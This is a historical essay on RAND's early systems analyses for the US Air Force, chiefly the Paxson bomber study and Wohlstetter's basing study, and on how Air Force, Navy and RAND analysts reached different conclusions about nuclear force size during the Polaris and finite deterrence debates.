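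The Air Force had made up its mind by then. Its aircraft review board had decided on a bomber by January 1949, when one member remarked that RAND's people would, without their jobs there, "be employed as assistant professors in physics in small colleges." LeMay, who now commanded SAC, had publicly backed the B-52. Collbohm recalled that when LeMay's deputy, General Thomas Power, heard an early version of the results, he behaved as if his visitors were "a bunch of Congressmen and he was defending the Air Force."

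Collbohm had promised the Air Force that any finding suggesting a policy change "should be taken up within the family first", and RAND more or less did so. On 9 January 1950 it briefed General Vandenberg, the chief of staff, and about twenty of his officers. Later that month more than 200 people from all the services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Bureau of the Budget heard the results. LeMay got a separate briefing in Omaha on 30 January.

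LeMay had been more open to the idea in November 1949, when he conceded that SAC might be better off with "ninety mile an hour boxcars but a hell of a lot of them." But he doubted the Air Materiel Command's figures, which made turboprop engines look much cheaper than jets, and sent RAND back to the command. It replied that its original estimates had been wrong and that the difference was much smaller. Collbohm and Paxson suspected officers of changing the numbers to undermine the study. There is no proof that they did, but RAND depended on the Air Force for much of its data and had no easy way to check it.

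### Why Paxson got the answer he did

Some of the Air Force's objections to Paxson's study were plainly self-interested. Officers who were trying to build up a young service saw no sense in assuming a fixed budget, and many were pilots who wanted the highest and fastest aircraft they could get. But they also had better arguments. Paxson's data on engines and electronics were out of date, and he had left out the hydrogen bomb, although RAND knew about the programme. Bombs were getting smaller, which weakened his case that jets would be too heavy or expensive for long missions. He had also put no value on the lives of aircrews and had counted only one strike, when the war plans called for a series.

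An invented example shows how much that last choice could matter. Suppose the same budget buys either 200 cheap bombers or 100 fast ones. On each mission, half of the cheap bombers and four-fifths of the fast ones hit a target and come home, and the rest are lost. If the war ends after one day and one strike, the cheap force hits more targets, 100 against 80. If it lasts for three strikes, the fast force hits more, about 195 (80, 64 and about 51) against 175 (100, 50 and 25). The cheap force also loses 100 crews on the first day, while the fast force loses 20.

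Paxson limited the study to the first strike mainly because he lacked data, especially on Soviet air defences, and had to simplify. This method introduced a bias that happened to go against the sponsor. Hounshell calls the study a "debacle" and blames assumptions such as the single strike. He also complains that it ignored how little fissile material the United States had. That complaint is hard to reconcile with an Air Force memorandum of April 1950, which stated the problem with a fixed supply, though Paxson may have set the supply too high.

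In September 1950 RAND issued a follow-up study that allowed for several strikes, which was a fair correction. But RAND also decided against recommending one particular aircraft, to avoid angering the Air Force further. The study offered three options: a turboprop that needed no refuelling, a jet refuelled once, and the same jet refuelled twice. The Air Force chose the jet. Szalai concludes that the study had "succumbed to Air Force requirements". That seems a little too strong, since the turboprop was still on the list and the new analysis had given no definite answer. Still, this is the closest either case comes to a conclusion softened for the client's sake.

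The Air Force did not end RAND's contract. Edward Quade, Paxson's deputy, remembered that officers "didn't like the answer but they liked the study", and in a 1950 memorandum the Air Staff praised the study's method but rejected the aircraft it recommended. It also helped RAND that the Korean War broke out in June 1950, because larger budgets made the choice between bombers less urgent.

The failure led RAND to begin a long review of how to choose an objective. A second broad study, of air defence, also disappointed, and in 1951 RAND decided to concentrate on narrower problems "in which large payoffs may exist". The basing study, which was one of these, used much simpler mathematics than Paxson had and tried several assumptions about the enemy, to find a system that would do well under most of them.

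### A new question about bases

In 1951 the Air Staff, the service's headquarters staff, asked RAND where to put new overseas bases. The Air Force had about $3.5 billion to build bases in the 1952 budget, almost half of it for bases abroad, and its rules for choosing sites dealt mainly with the cost of each base. Hitch offered the problem to Wohlstetter, who found it dull as posed. He asked instead what the bombers could do after a surprise attack. He later called framing the question "the most important phase of any inquiry". His wife Roberta, also at RAND, was writing a book about Pearl Harbor, which gave him a good example of such an attack. Two economists, Henry Rowen and Fred Hoffman, and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz, joined him.

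The case for bases close to the Soviet Union was strong. Most of SAC's bombers in 1956 would be B-47s, medium jets that could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* reproduces Vandenberg's testimony to senators that a bomber that had to refuel two or three times in the air would fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20, so the Air Force would have to be five or six times as large to do the job efficiently.

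SAC therefore planned to keep most of its 1,600 or so B-47s, including reconnaissance versions, on about 30 bases in the United States in peacetime, and to fly them abroad when war broke out. The bombers would spend several days on overseas bases before their first strike, then continue to operate from there. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) tested this plan in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, usually known by its report number, R-266. They considered four distances from a base: to its targets, to the best places to enter Soviet air defences, to its supplies in the United States, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. A base near the targets shortened the missions, but it was also near the Soviet bombers.

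The team compared four ways of operating the same aircraft:

- from advanced overseas bases, close to the Soviet Union;
- from intermediate overseas bases, further back;
- from the United States, with tanker aircraft refuelling the bombers in the air;
- from the United States, with the bombers landing briefly overseas to refuel on the ground.

Bombers flying from bases in the United States would have to travel between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles to reach their targets. Refuelling them in the air was expensive. A force of B-47s and tankers attacking from 3,600 miles cost three times as much as B-47s attacking from 1,750 miles without tankers. It cost five times as much at 4,200 miles and ten times as much at 5,200 miles. Refuelling on the ground was far cheaper. A well-equipped refuelling base added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing based in the United States,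 excluding defence and expected damage.

Bombers at overseas operating bases would be on the ground when Soviet aircraft arrived. All the planned bases were within range of Soviet medium bombers, and a third were also within range of light bombers. Five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor, and crews there would rarely have time to take off.

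Bombers based in the United States were safer, provided they had adequate warning of an attack. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that if the Soviet Union used 120 bombs against SAC's American bases, it could destroy or badly damage 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers without adequate warning, but less than 20 percent with it. Many of the bases did not yet have adequate warning. Eighteen of the 30 were near a coast or the Canadian border and could expect less than two hours' warning, and some less than one.

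Refuelling bases offered a way to use forward airfields without keeping bombers on them. At a base near enemy territory, a B-47 would land, refuel and leave within two or three hours. Air Force intelligence thought the Soviet Union would need at least four and a half hours to detect and attack bombers in Britain, and at least ten and a half for those in French Morocco. The planners could also vary the timetable, send aircraft on feints and put dummy B-47s on empty fields. Stronger fuel stores, shelters and other protection would cost about $10 million a base. The team calculated that if there were 60 such bases, a Soviet planner would need about 300 very large bombs to be 80 percent sure of closing 35 of them, even with quite accurate bombing.

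### Bombers lost on the ground

For the final comparison, the team estimated what it would cost each system to carry out the same campaign against Soviet industry. The Soviet Union always attacked first, and after that Soviet bombers usually attacked the bases between American strikes. At the low level of attack, the Soviet Union aimed 30 atomic bombs at SAC, and at the high level 240. The moderate level was apparently 120, the figure the report's summary gives for a case with the same result.

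Each force had to include spare bombers to replace expected losses, both over the Soviet Union and on the ground. The overseas force in the table is the one on advanced bases. The costs cover three years and exclude equipment the Air Force already had.

| Soviet attack on SAC | Basing system | B-47s needed | B-47s to replace ground losses | Cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Overseas bases | 1,937 | 580 | 28.4 |
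| Low | Refuelled in the air | 1,599 | 22 | 36.0 |
| Low | Refuelled on the ground | 1,270 | 40 | 18.3 |
| Moderate | Overseas bases | 2,793 | 1,500 | 42.5 |
| Moderate | Refuelled in the air | 1,833 | 256 | 41.8 |
| Moderate | Refuelled on the ground | 1,625 | 395 | 22.3 |
| High | Overseas bases | 4,313 | 3,020 | 59.8 |
| High | Refuelled in the air | 2,554 | 977 | 59.6 |
| High | Refuelled on the ground | 2,263 | 913 | 30.2 |

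Under the moderate attack, the overseas force needed 2,793 B-47s, of which 1,020 would fly the missions, 273 would replace losses in the air and 1,500, more than half, would replace aircraft destroyed on the ground. The bombers cost $27.4 billion, and tankers, bases and base defences added $19.7 billion. The Air Force already had $4.6 billion worth of what it needed, which left $42.5 billion still to be funded.

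The force that refuelled on the ground needed 1,230 B-47s for its missions and 395 to replace ground losses. It had no reserve for losses in the air because every available bomber flew on each strike. The bombers cost $15.9 billion, and the tankers, bases and defences cost $10.5 billion. Subtracting $4.1 billion for existing equipment left a total of $22.3 billion, a little over half the cost of the overseas force for the same destruction.

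RAND did not need to exaggerate the Soviet threat to get this result. Refuelling on the ground was already more than a third cheaper than overseas basing when only 30 bombs fell on SAC, and the team had assumed better defences for the overseas force than the Air Force planned to provide. The results for heavy bombers were similar. A B-52 force that refuelled in the air cost at least 70 percent more than one that refuelled on the ground. The intermediate bases did worst, because they required long flights and were still nearly as exposed to attack.

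Other assumptions did favour the recommendation. In every system, the American bases were well inside the radar network, which helped the home-based forces most. At the high level of attack, the Soviet Union got two strikes for every one by the overseas force. Nearly all the campaigns were against industry, and the analysts admitted that overseas bases would have an advantage against moving armies, where the list of targets changed quickly. Different assumptions might have narrowed the gap, but they seem unlikely to have closed it.

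### Briefings, resistance and influence

Wohlstetter already claimed in the first draft, in late spring 1952, that a surprise attack could destroy at least half of SAC in the later 1950s. Vandenberg had the work sped up that year. In early 1953 the team began briefing the Air Force, with a 30-page summary, R-244-S, to accompany the talks. Szalai found that RAND put the summary in a special series that it left out of its publications index, because it feared a bad reaction to criticism of Air Force policy. The full report followed in April 1954.

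The Air Staff set up a committee to analyse the study, and the team also presented it to the Air Force Council, a group of senior generals. Officers generally received the study well, and much better than they had received Paxson's. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the follow-up known as R-290, lists the committee's September 1953 report among several studies that found a feasible attack on SAC would be devastating. If that summary is fair, the Air Force's own staff had checked the unwelcome finding and agreed with it.

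SAC had less reason to be grateful than the Air Staff, which had asked for the study, because SAC had to answer for the plan. LeMay expected to strike first if war looked certain, and thought that a Soviet attack would take weeks to prepare, so he had little need to worry about bombers being caught on the ground. In the late 1950s, according to a story that Szalai takes from the journalist Fred Kaplan, LeMay told a presidential adviser, Robert Sprague, that he would destroy the Soviet bombers before they took off. LeMay allegedly replied "It's my policy" when Sprague objected that this was not national policy.

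LeMay, however, already knew that forward bases were risky. A report of February 1950 had warned that bases in Britain might be "Pearl Harbored" at the start of a war, and he wanted bombers that could attack from the United States. RAND agreed that the bombers should be based there, but disagreed with him about how they should reach their targets. LeMay preferred aerial refuelling and, later, longer-range bombers.

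By early 1954 the Air Force had changed its plans so that some B-47 wings would operate from the United States and stage through overseas bases. This resembled RAND's recommendation, and the team had been giving briefings for a year. But Wohlstetter and colleagues themselves attributed the changes to the growing Soviet nuclear stockpile, and acknowledged that the Air Force had always planned to use its heavy bombers in much the same way. RAND was partly arguing for extending an existing practice to the B-47s, which must have made its advice easier to accept.

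The Air Force was slow to adopt the other measures. Szalai concludes that it accepted the idea of vulnerability well before it did much about it, and that most of the protective measures came only in the late 1950s. The follow-up report of 1956 supports this conclusion. It found that bombers or missiles could destroy SAC's planned force in the United States as well as the forces overseas, that the American warning system had "large holes", and that SAC responded too slowly to get its aircraft away. RAND wrote that improvements were planned in most of these areas, "but not enough in any of them."

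People at RAND gave a more triumphant account. Quade called the basing work an outstanding analysis with a significant effect on American strategy. Collbohm said in an interview that a study costing a few hundred thousand dollars had saved the Air Force more than a billion. That saving depends on what the Air Force would have built without the study, and the Air Force was already reconsidering its plans. Szalai attributes the saving to replacing overseas bases with refuelling in the air, but R-266 had rejected that option as far too expensive.

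Hounshell thinks the study probably had more effect on Air Force policy than any other RAND systems analysis before 1962. He also complains that historians have written so much about this one study that they have distorted the history of RAND. Both points seem right. The study probably made the Air Force take the danger more seriously and act on it sooner, but no one can say by how much, because the growing Soviet arsenal was having the same effect.

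### Criticising a plan and criticising a mission

An adviser can criticise a client's plan while accepting the client's mission. The plan covers the means, such as which aircraft to buy and where to keep them. The mission is the job that justifies the organisation's existence and budget. A consultant will probably find it easier to tell a railway that its timetable is hopeless, which criticises the plan, than that passengers would be better off on buses, which criticises the mission.

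Paxson and Wohlstetter both criticised plans, but neither asked whether SAC should be preparing to destroy Soviet industry, or whether another service could deter the Soviet Union for less money. R-266 recommended the bombers that the Air Force had already chosen, in roughly the planned numbers, on mostly the same overseas sites. It called the plan it proposed to replace "ingenious". Paxson's advice was harder to accept because it threatened the aircraft that the Air Force badly wanted. This may explain its worse reception just as well as his mistakes do.

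The basing study also served the Air Force's interests in the long run. A bomber force that could not survive an attack made the service look bad, and if the Navy had noticed the weakness first, it could have used it against the Air Force. If the Air Force found the weakness itself, it could ask for money to fix it. This does not mean that Wohlstetter wrote the study to help the Air Force against the Navy, since the danger to the bombers was real and the country also had an interest in their survival. But the case is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, because the Air Force had every reason to want the problem fixed.

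The 1956 follow-up went further in some respects. Politicians and officers were then arguing over whether SAC needed more money to keep up with Soviet bomber production. RAND called matching the Russians plane for plane "irrelevant to the problem of deterrence" in the strict sense, because deterrence depended on the force that would survive an attack, and warned that a large but unprotected force might invite one. RAND also rejected the idea that SAC could solve the problem by attacking first. An American decision to go to war would need time and wide consultation, during which the plan might leak. The United States also could not count on a first strike to destroy the Soviet force, because the Soviet Union could protect its bombers too. All of this contradicted LeMay's view of how SAC would fight.

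The same report recommended about fifty measures, which would cost about 5 percent of what the Air Force already planned to spend on SAC and its defence. It took no position on the next question, whether the country needed more B-52s or fewer, and said it had not studied the best size for the force or its budget. There may have been an innocent reason for this, since protecting a force is a large enough subject for one study. But the omission was also convenient, because a reader who accepted the argument about survival might well have concluded that a smaller, better-protected force was enough.

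RAND looks more independent than the analysts the Air Force employed directly. In *The Air Force and Operations Research*, Perry (1969) thought that analysts at Air Force headquarters had sensed it was futile to raise issues the service did not want to face. They kept to subjects that were easy to measure, such as bombing accuracy. The systems analysis offices the Air Force later set up often worked to rebut outside studies and protect existing policy. Perry thought this failure of in-house analysis helped explain why RAND and similar organisations grew.

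Perry's explanation is plausible. An officer's staff depended on him for promotion and daily work, while RAND's contract and its distance from Washington left its analysts freer to criticise the Air Force's plans, though mostly in secret and to the Air Force first. But Perry worked for RAND, which gave him an interest in making this argument, and he relied on another historian's account of the headquarters staff. The groups also differed in size and purpose, which may account for some of the contrast.

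A harder test would be a study whose honest answer could have reduced the Air Force's budget or role. For example, RAND might have found that the Navy's carriers or missile submarines were better than bombers at equal cost, or that half of the planned B-52s would be enough. Such a report would be the strongest evidence of independence if it reached people who could act on it against the Air Force's wishes, such as the Secretary of Defense or Congress, and if it appeared before 1961, when OSD became an alternative client. An answer in the Air Force's favour would not prove bias, since it might be correct, but it would look more suspicious if Navy-funded analysts with the same facts favoured the Navy.

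## Did conclusions follow the service that paid?

From about 1957 to 1962 the services argued over how large a nuclear force the United States needed, and most analysts gave answers that suited whoever paid them. The Navy's analysts thought that a few dozen missile submarines could meet most of that need. RAND's analysts wanted a larger and more varied force, with the Air Force in the leading role. The Army's analysts worked mainly on land warfare, which mattered most in limited wars, those short of an all-out nuclear exchange.

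Payment could produce this pattern, but so could hiring people who already agreed or giving them different facts. The question may also have had no neutral answer. Most of the documents in the dispute were secret when written, so their writers could be frank about their reasons.

### The Navy's case for a finite force

The Navy's argument centred on Polaris, a missile that a submarine could fire from under water. The programme began at the start of 1957, and by the end of 1960 the first submarine was on patrol with 16 missiles. In *How Much is Enough?*, Burr (2009) published many of the Navy's internal papers from these years. In early 1957 Admiral Ruthven Libby, who was in charge of plans and policy, wrote that missile submarines could replace much of SAC's striking power and were a better use of money than more B-52s.

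The Naval Warfare Analysis Group (NAVWAG), a small civilian team that the Navy employed through MIT, helped turn this idea into a strategy. It worked much closer to its client than RAND did. According to the cover of its first study, *Introduction of the Fleet Ballistic Missile into Service* (1957), the group was in the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, under Rear Admiral Roy Johnson's long-range planners.

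Three weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Johnson wrote a U.S. Navy memorandum, *Preliminary Views on POLARIS in Relation to Recent Events* (1957), that drew heavily on the "basic philosophy" of the group's fifth study, NAVWAG-5. He argued that the country's ultimate deterrent had to be invulnerable above all, and that no other naval weapon promised to be as safe from attack as Polaris before 1970.

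In December 1957 Johnson's planners and NAVWAG set out the whole case in the U.S. Navy's *Adaptation of the National Military Posture to the era of Nuclear Parity*. They had started from a study of the minimum number of targets needed, but decided that it didn't address the main disagreement between the Navy and SAC, which was more about objectives than military means. SAC wanted to destroy Soviet bombers and missiles before they could attack. Johnson's group thought this impossible because Soviet secrecy would let the enemy launch first, and considered it far more important to be certain of retaliating.

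A few weapons would then be enough, if they were sure to arrive. The group estimated that the first ten delivered would cause a quarter of the casualties that a hundred would cause, so each of the first ten would cause about three times as many casualties as each of the next ninety, presumably because the largest cities would be hit first. The group thought a tenth or even a hundredth of SAC's capability would be better than the existing force if its delivery was assured. It called destroying much more than 30 percent of the urban population "militarily wasteful", and would have aimed any further weapons at major military and industrial targets.

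Submarines also gave a president time to think. If neither side could disarm the other, neither would gain by shooting first, and a false alarm would be less dangerous. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations from 1955 to 1961, stressed this point. He thought about 40 submarines would be reasonable, though he did not propose scrapping every bomber and land-based missile. Commander Paul Backus named the idea finite deterrence in a prize-winning article of March 1959.

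The Navy later estimated that it needed about 45 submarines to threaten the targets on its list. In early 1960, Maurice Stans, President Eisenhower's budget director, heard that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, enough "to destroy all of Russia". He asked why the country needed the other missiles, the bombers and the overseas bases. According to Stans, defence officials answered that this was "someone else's problem."

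The Navy's own papers show that it had much to gain from this argument. The December paper put a limit on nuclear forces but recognised "no fixed limit to the force levels desired" for conventional forces, including improved aircraft carriers. Some officers wanted to put Polaris on a planned nuclear-powered carrier to help get the ship approved. Johnson objected in his October memorandum that if carriers took on this job, Congress or the Pentagon might ask why the Navy needed a new one when a smaller, cheaper Polaris ship would do. He also warned that any ship carrying the national deterrent would be too precious to use in a limited war, and that the Navy would lose the freedom to send it where it liked.

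This doesn't make the argument for submarines wrong. Johnson seems to have believed it, and he used it to resist colleagues who wanted to put Polaris on almost any available vessel. But he was clearly thinking about the Navy's future as well as the country's.

### How the objective set the number

A short calculation shows why the choice of targets mattered so much. Suppose each missile independently destroys its target with probability p. Then n missiles all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

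The following numbers are illustrative. If each missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target (p = 0.5), three missiles give an 87.5 percent chance and four give about 94 percent. A planner who wants at least a 90 percent chance must assign four missiles to each target. A list of 200 cities needs 800 missiles, while a list of 1,000 military targets needs 4,000. If the Soviet Union then builds 100 more bases, the counterforce planner needs another 400 missiles, but the planner targeting cities needs no more, provided the missiles remain as likely to survive and get through.

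Two analysts could agree about the missile, the 90 percent standard and the arithmetic, yet one could still ask for five times as many missiles as the other without distorting any figures.

The real plans also differed in size mainly because their target lists differed in length. The Navy's 45 submarines would have carried 720 missiles for 232 targets, about three for each. In 1960 the government drew up its first joint plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, which aimed more than 3,200 weapons at over a thousand targets, again about three for each. The counts are not strictly comparable, since some submarines would have been in port and bombers carried several weapons.

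Whoever wrote the list therefore had great influence over the budget. Burke wanted the Joint Chiefs to write it, but in August 1960 Eisenhower gave the job to a new staff under SAC's commander. The Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Burke the list would be small, but Burke correctly expected a big one. Burke complained to the Secretary of the Navy that the Air Force's leaders were "smart and ruthless" and used the same techniques as the Communists.

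Military targets could also need more missiles each. In *Polaris Weapon System*, a RAND assessment for the Air Staff, Oliver (1958) calculated that it would take eight Polaris missiles to have a 90 percent chance of destroying one protected target, which corresponds to a p of about 0.25 in the formula above. Polaris was not accurate enough for such targets, so a commitment to counterforce favoured other weapons, and more of them. Oliver mentioned bombers and larger land-based missiles, both of which were Air Force weapons.

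But the size of the Navy's "finite" force depended on a judgment about how much damage would deter the Soviet leaders. Oliver found that killing half the people in the large cities would take about twice as many missiles as killing a quarter, and that killing three quarters would double the number again. Soviet shelters could also raise the number.

### RAND's answer to the Navy

RAND did not disparage the Navy's missile to please the Air Force. Oliver's memorandum of October 1958 responded to the Air Staff's interest in a "factual and unbiased assessment" of Polaris, and most of what he wrote about the submarine would have pleased Burke. He thought it might stay in action for weeks or months after a surprise attack, which no other planned American system could do, and that Soviet forces would find it extremely difficult to track if it was quiet and its captain used sensible tactics.

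Oliver did see a danger from Soviet aircraft that could spot a missile as it rose from the sea and then attack the submarine. Fifteen aircraft on patrol could cover an important part of the Norwegian Sea, but covering five million square miles of ocean would require 250 on patrol at any time and about 1,000 altogether. He also pointed to weaknesses in navigation and, above all, in communications, because the Navy would rely mainly on three vulnerable radio stations to send its orders.

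He concluded that Polaris was a reasonable part of the American force but could not meet all its needs. He thought the United States also needed counterforce to limit the damage to itself if deterrence failed. RAND and the Navy nearly agreed about the survival of the submarines. Their disagreement, as Johnson's group had said, was over what a nuclear force was for.

The fullest reply came from Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (RM-2373). They noted that theories of minimum deterrence were especially common in the other services, but denied that their criticism of these theories was partisan. They objected because they thought deterrence was not easy and was not all the country needed from its nuclear forces.

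On the first point, Wohlstetter and Rowen examined the Navy's own figures. Analysts at the Naval Ordnance Test Station at China Lake, California, had proposed in one study killing a quarter of the people in the 50 largest Soviet cities, and in another a third of the people in 76 cities. Backus had written of about 200 targets. Wohlstetter and Rowen calculated that meeting these standards would kill at most about 12 million people. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million in the Second World War and recovered.

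Wohlstetter and Rowen thought Soviet leaders would take the prospect of ten million deaths seriously but would weigh it against other risks. In a crisis, the leaders might believe that an American attack was coming and would kill 150 million of their people. Striking first and losing ten million could then look safer. To deter them even in that position, the United States would have to threaten many times ten million deaths and damage that lasted a generation, using only the forces that survived a surprise attack. Wohlstetter and Rowen doubted that enough would survive under existing plans, although they relied partly on forecasts of Soviet missile numbers that proved far too high.

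Their second argument was that the country needed insurance, because even a good deterrent might fail through an accident or a misreading of the enemy's intentions. In an example set in 1963, they estimated that a badly coordinated Soviet attack could kill 160 million Americans if the country had no counterforce and no effective defences. A modest counterforce capability, with better protection for the bombers, missiles and air defences, might reduce this to 60 million, and fallout shelters might reduce it further, to about 30 million. These estimates were preliminary, and they admitted that no one could be confident of such a result. They also admitted that a country able to limit its own losses might frighten its enemy into attacking first, but judged this risk tolerable because tens of millions of Americans would still die in a war.

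Intelligent people could have decent reasons for favoring either finite deterrence or counterforce. Finite deterrence offered no good plan for what to do if it failed, but counterforce had no natural limit, and nobody could say how much damage it would prevent.

Wohlstetter and Rowen of RAND wanted to add at least $2.5 billion a year to planned spending on deterring a general war. Over the four or five years they proposed, that came to between $10 billion and $12.5 billion. Oliver had put the cost of nine Polaris submarines at about $1.26 billion to buy and $153 million a year to run, not counting development. At those prices, buying 45 submarines and running them for five years would have cost roughly $10 billion, about the low end of the proposed increase.

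The Air Force could be content with this, and with Wohlstetter and Rowen's view that it would "continue to play the major role" in general war. It had less reason to like other parts of the memorandum. Wohlstetter and Rowen called Polaris "an extremely promising system" and wanted more of it. They would have paid for much of that by cutting the Navy's largest carriers, but they would also have retired the Air Force's B-47s much sooner than planned. They expected a joint study of offensive forces by RAND and the Air Staff to find other savings. They also thought that many opponents of minimum deterrence contradicted themselves. These opponents assumed that a Soviet surprise attack could hardly weaken American retaliation, but that an American counterattack, launched from a damaged force, could save the country.

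### Limited war and the Army

The Navy's planners and RAND's Wohlstetter and Rowen also wanted better conventional forces. Johnson's group thought that nuclear parity would encourage the Soviet Union to start smaller conflicts, and blamed the West's inaction over Hungary in 1956 on a lack of divisions in Europe. Wohlstetter and Rowen agreed that the threat of general war would deter fewer and fewer kinds of aggression, and criticised the Air Force by name for neglecting non-nuclear combat. The service had apparently budgeted only $21 million for research on tactical aviation over four years, out of nearly $12 billion for all research and development.

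The work of the Army's Operations Research Office was closest to limited war, so its analysts had reason to care about such wars regardless of their views on Polaris. This is better evidence that a sponsor chose the subject than that it changed anyone's conclusion.

The Army did not stick to limited war either. It was developing Nike-Zeus, a missile meant to shoot down other missiles, and Wohlstetter and Rowen complained that the Army put too much effort into nearly strategic nuclear forces. The Army and the Air Force were both competing with Polaris for money, and both doubted its accuracy when the Secretary of Defense invited the services to comment on one another's programmes in 1958. The Army also called the missile's feasibility "unproved".

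### An article the Air Force could use

In January 1959 Wohlstetter took his argument about surviving an attack to the readers of *Foreign Affairs*, a journal of international politics. Wohlstetter (1959), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, attacked the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. To provide a second-strike capability, a weapon had to get over six hurdles. It had to:

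- operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive an order to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory;
- get past the defences there;
- destroy a target that shelters or evacuation might protect.

This made the problem much harder than comparing the two sides' arsenals. A hypothetical weapon with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles would have only about a 33 percent chance of clearing all five. No weapon looked best at every hurdle. Polaris would do well at surviving an attack, but it might not receive its orders and could carry few decoys to get past enemy defences. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but that it would take about 60 if the city had good shelters.

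Several of the article's arguments were awkward for the Air Force. Wohlstetter thought its new medium-range missiles in Europe would be too exposed to do much for deterrence. He warned that keeping forces on high alert raised the risk of an accident. He also wanted a more serious effort, especially in modern conventional weapons, to prepare for limited aggression.

*Air Force* magazine reprinted the article the next month. The magazine was the journal of the Air Force Association, a private group of the service's supporters, so the reprint was not an official endorsement. The editor, John Loosbrock, praised the article in an introduction as an answer to minimum deterrence. He suggested that some people held that theory out of "tradition, vested interest, or ignorance" and wanted to move money from SAC to less vital missions.

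Loosbrock was right that Wohlstetter rejected minimum deterrence, as Wohlstetter's memorandum with Rowen soon made clear. But Wohlstetter aimed the article at people who thought deterrence was automatic, and he did not use Loosbrock's label in it. Loosbrock also concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming", while Wohlstetter had warned against treating deterrence as a contest to match or exceed the enemy's forces. Loosbrock openly disagreed with Wohlstetter about conventional weapons, writing that under the existing budget rules the country could pay for them only by weakening SAC.

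Wohlstetter and Rowen rejected the budget rules, arguing that the economy could bear another $10 billion or even $20 billion a year for defence without great hardship, so the country did not have to choose. Loosbrock kept the part of the argument that supported SAC's budget and set aside the part that might have competed with it.

He printed the whole article unchanged, including the passages he disliked, and told his readers beforehand which part to accept. Wohlstetter's independence made the article more useful to the Air Force, because praise for a strong deterrent counted for more in *Foreign Affairs* than in a general's speech. The Navy's side had its own outlet in the *Proceedings* of the U.S. Naval Institute, which had published Backus's article. An officer who read only his own service's journal could easily have thought that the experts agreed with his chiefs.

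Air & Space Forces Magazine also published Wohlstetter's disagreement with an Air Force general. In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (1960), he replied to Major General Dale Smith, who had argued that missiles on overseas bases would put a Soviet attacker in a dilemma. Smith assumed that the United States might fire its missiles as soon as radar detected an attack. Wohlstetter disagreed "totally", because no one could call a missile back after a false alarm. He also calculated that in Smith's example of an attack from Vladivostok on San Francisco and Okinawa, the Americans would have about three minutes to read the radar, decide, launch and hit the Soviet base.

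The disagreement was real, but Wohlstetter had a powerful ally. SAC's commander had told Congress much the same thing about launching on radar warning. In the same reply, Wohlstetter repeated that he strongly disagreed with minimum deterrence.

### Who broke the pattern?

Some analysts and advisers reached conclusions that their employers' interests do not easily explain. Burr describes the first three cases in the table, and the others come from RAND.

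| Who | Who paid | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| WSEG, in its report WSEG-50 (1960) | Joint Chiefs of Staff and OSD | Sharply criticised counterforce, but found minimum deterrence not credible enough |
| Gerard Smith, head of policy planning (1959) | State Department | A "finite" list of targets, a smaller nuclear force and more conventional forces |
| Jerome Wiesner and the President's Science Advisory Committee (1961) | White House | Supported finite deterrence |
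| Brodie, Hitch and Marshall (about 1954) | Air Force, through RAND | Doubted that counterforce was feasible |
| Oliver (1958) | Air Force, through RAND | Polaris would be very hard to destroy and deserved a place in the force |
| Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) | Air Force, through RAND | Fewer B-47s, more Polaris submarines and more non-nuclear forces |

Smith and Wiesner show that people could believe in finite deterrence without being paid by the Navy. Smith wanted an alternative to threats of massive retaliation, which he thought less and less believable, and he expected allies to prefer a strategy that spread less fallout. Their support makes the Navy's view more respectable, but it does not show why the Navy's own analysts held it.

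WSEG-50 is harder to interpret. It criticised both sides, and it came from a group that answered to all the services. Its analysts may have been freer to be fair, or, as members of a joint body, they may have had to avoid giving any service a complete victory.

The RAND cases come closer to testing the effect of payment, but in none of them did an analyst fully side with a rival service against the Air Force. Oliver praised a rival's weapon but still wanted the Air Force's. Brodie, Hitch and Marshall doubted counterforce before Polaris existed, when their doubts did not yet help the Navy. The strongest exception would be a RAND study concluding that submarines could replace most of SAC, or a Navy study recommending that Polaris money go to the Air Force, but no one in the table went that far.

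RAND's analysts disagreed more openly about limited war. A 1966 U.S. Naval Institute article sorted writers on nuclear weapons into schools. It placed Wohlstetter and the RAND economist Malcolm Hoag among those who emphasised conventional forces, and Brodie among those who saw more use for small nuclear weapons on the battlefield. But it put all three in a broader school that thought minimum deterrence was not enough. Three analysts are too few to prove much, but their positions fit the idea that RAND allowed more disagreement on questions that mattered less to SAC.

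### Payment and the other explanations

Differences in information explain part of the split. RAND had the secret intelligence that seems to have changed Marshall's mind about counterforce, while the Navy had spent years hunting submarines and knew how hard they were to find. Each group was likely to trust the weapon or strategy it understood best. But the groups also shared a good deal of information, so these differences cannot explain everything. Oliver got much of his data from the Navy office that managed Polaris, and he broadly confirmed the Navy's hopes about Polaris's survival.

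Selection probably explains more. NAVWAG's analysts worked inside the office that planned the Navy's future, and an analyst who thought the main task was destroying Soviet bases would have been an odd choice for it. The same people also tended to do several kinds of work. Backus, who named finite deterrence, was one of two officers offered as contacts for the U.S. Navy's *Cost Effectiveness of POLARIS vs. MINUTEMAN* (1958), which compared Polaris with the Air Force's new solid-fuel missile. The Special Projects Office, which ran the Polaris programme, made its own comparison in *A Comparison of the Polaris and Hardened and Dispersed Minuteman Weapons Systems* (1961). Nobody needed to bribe these people, because their job was to make Polaris succeed.

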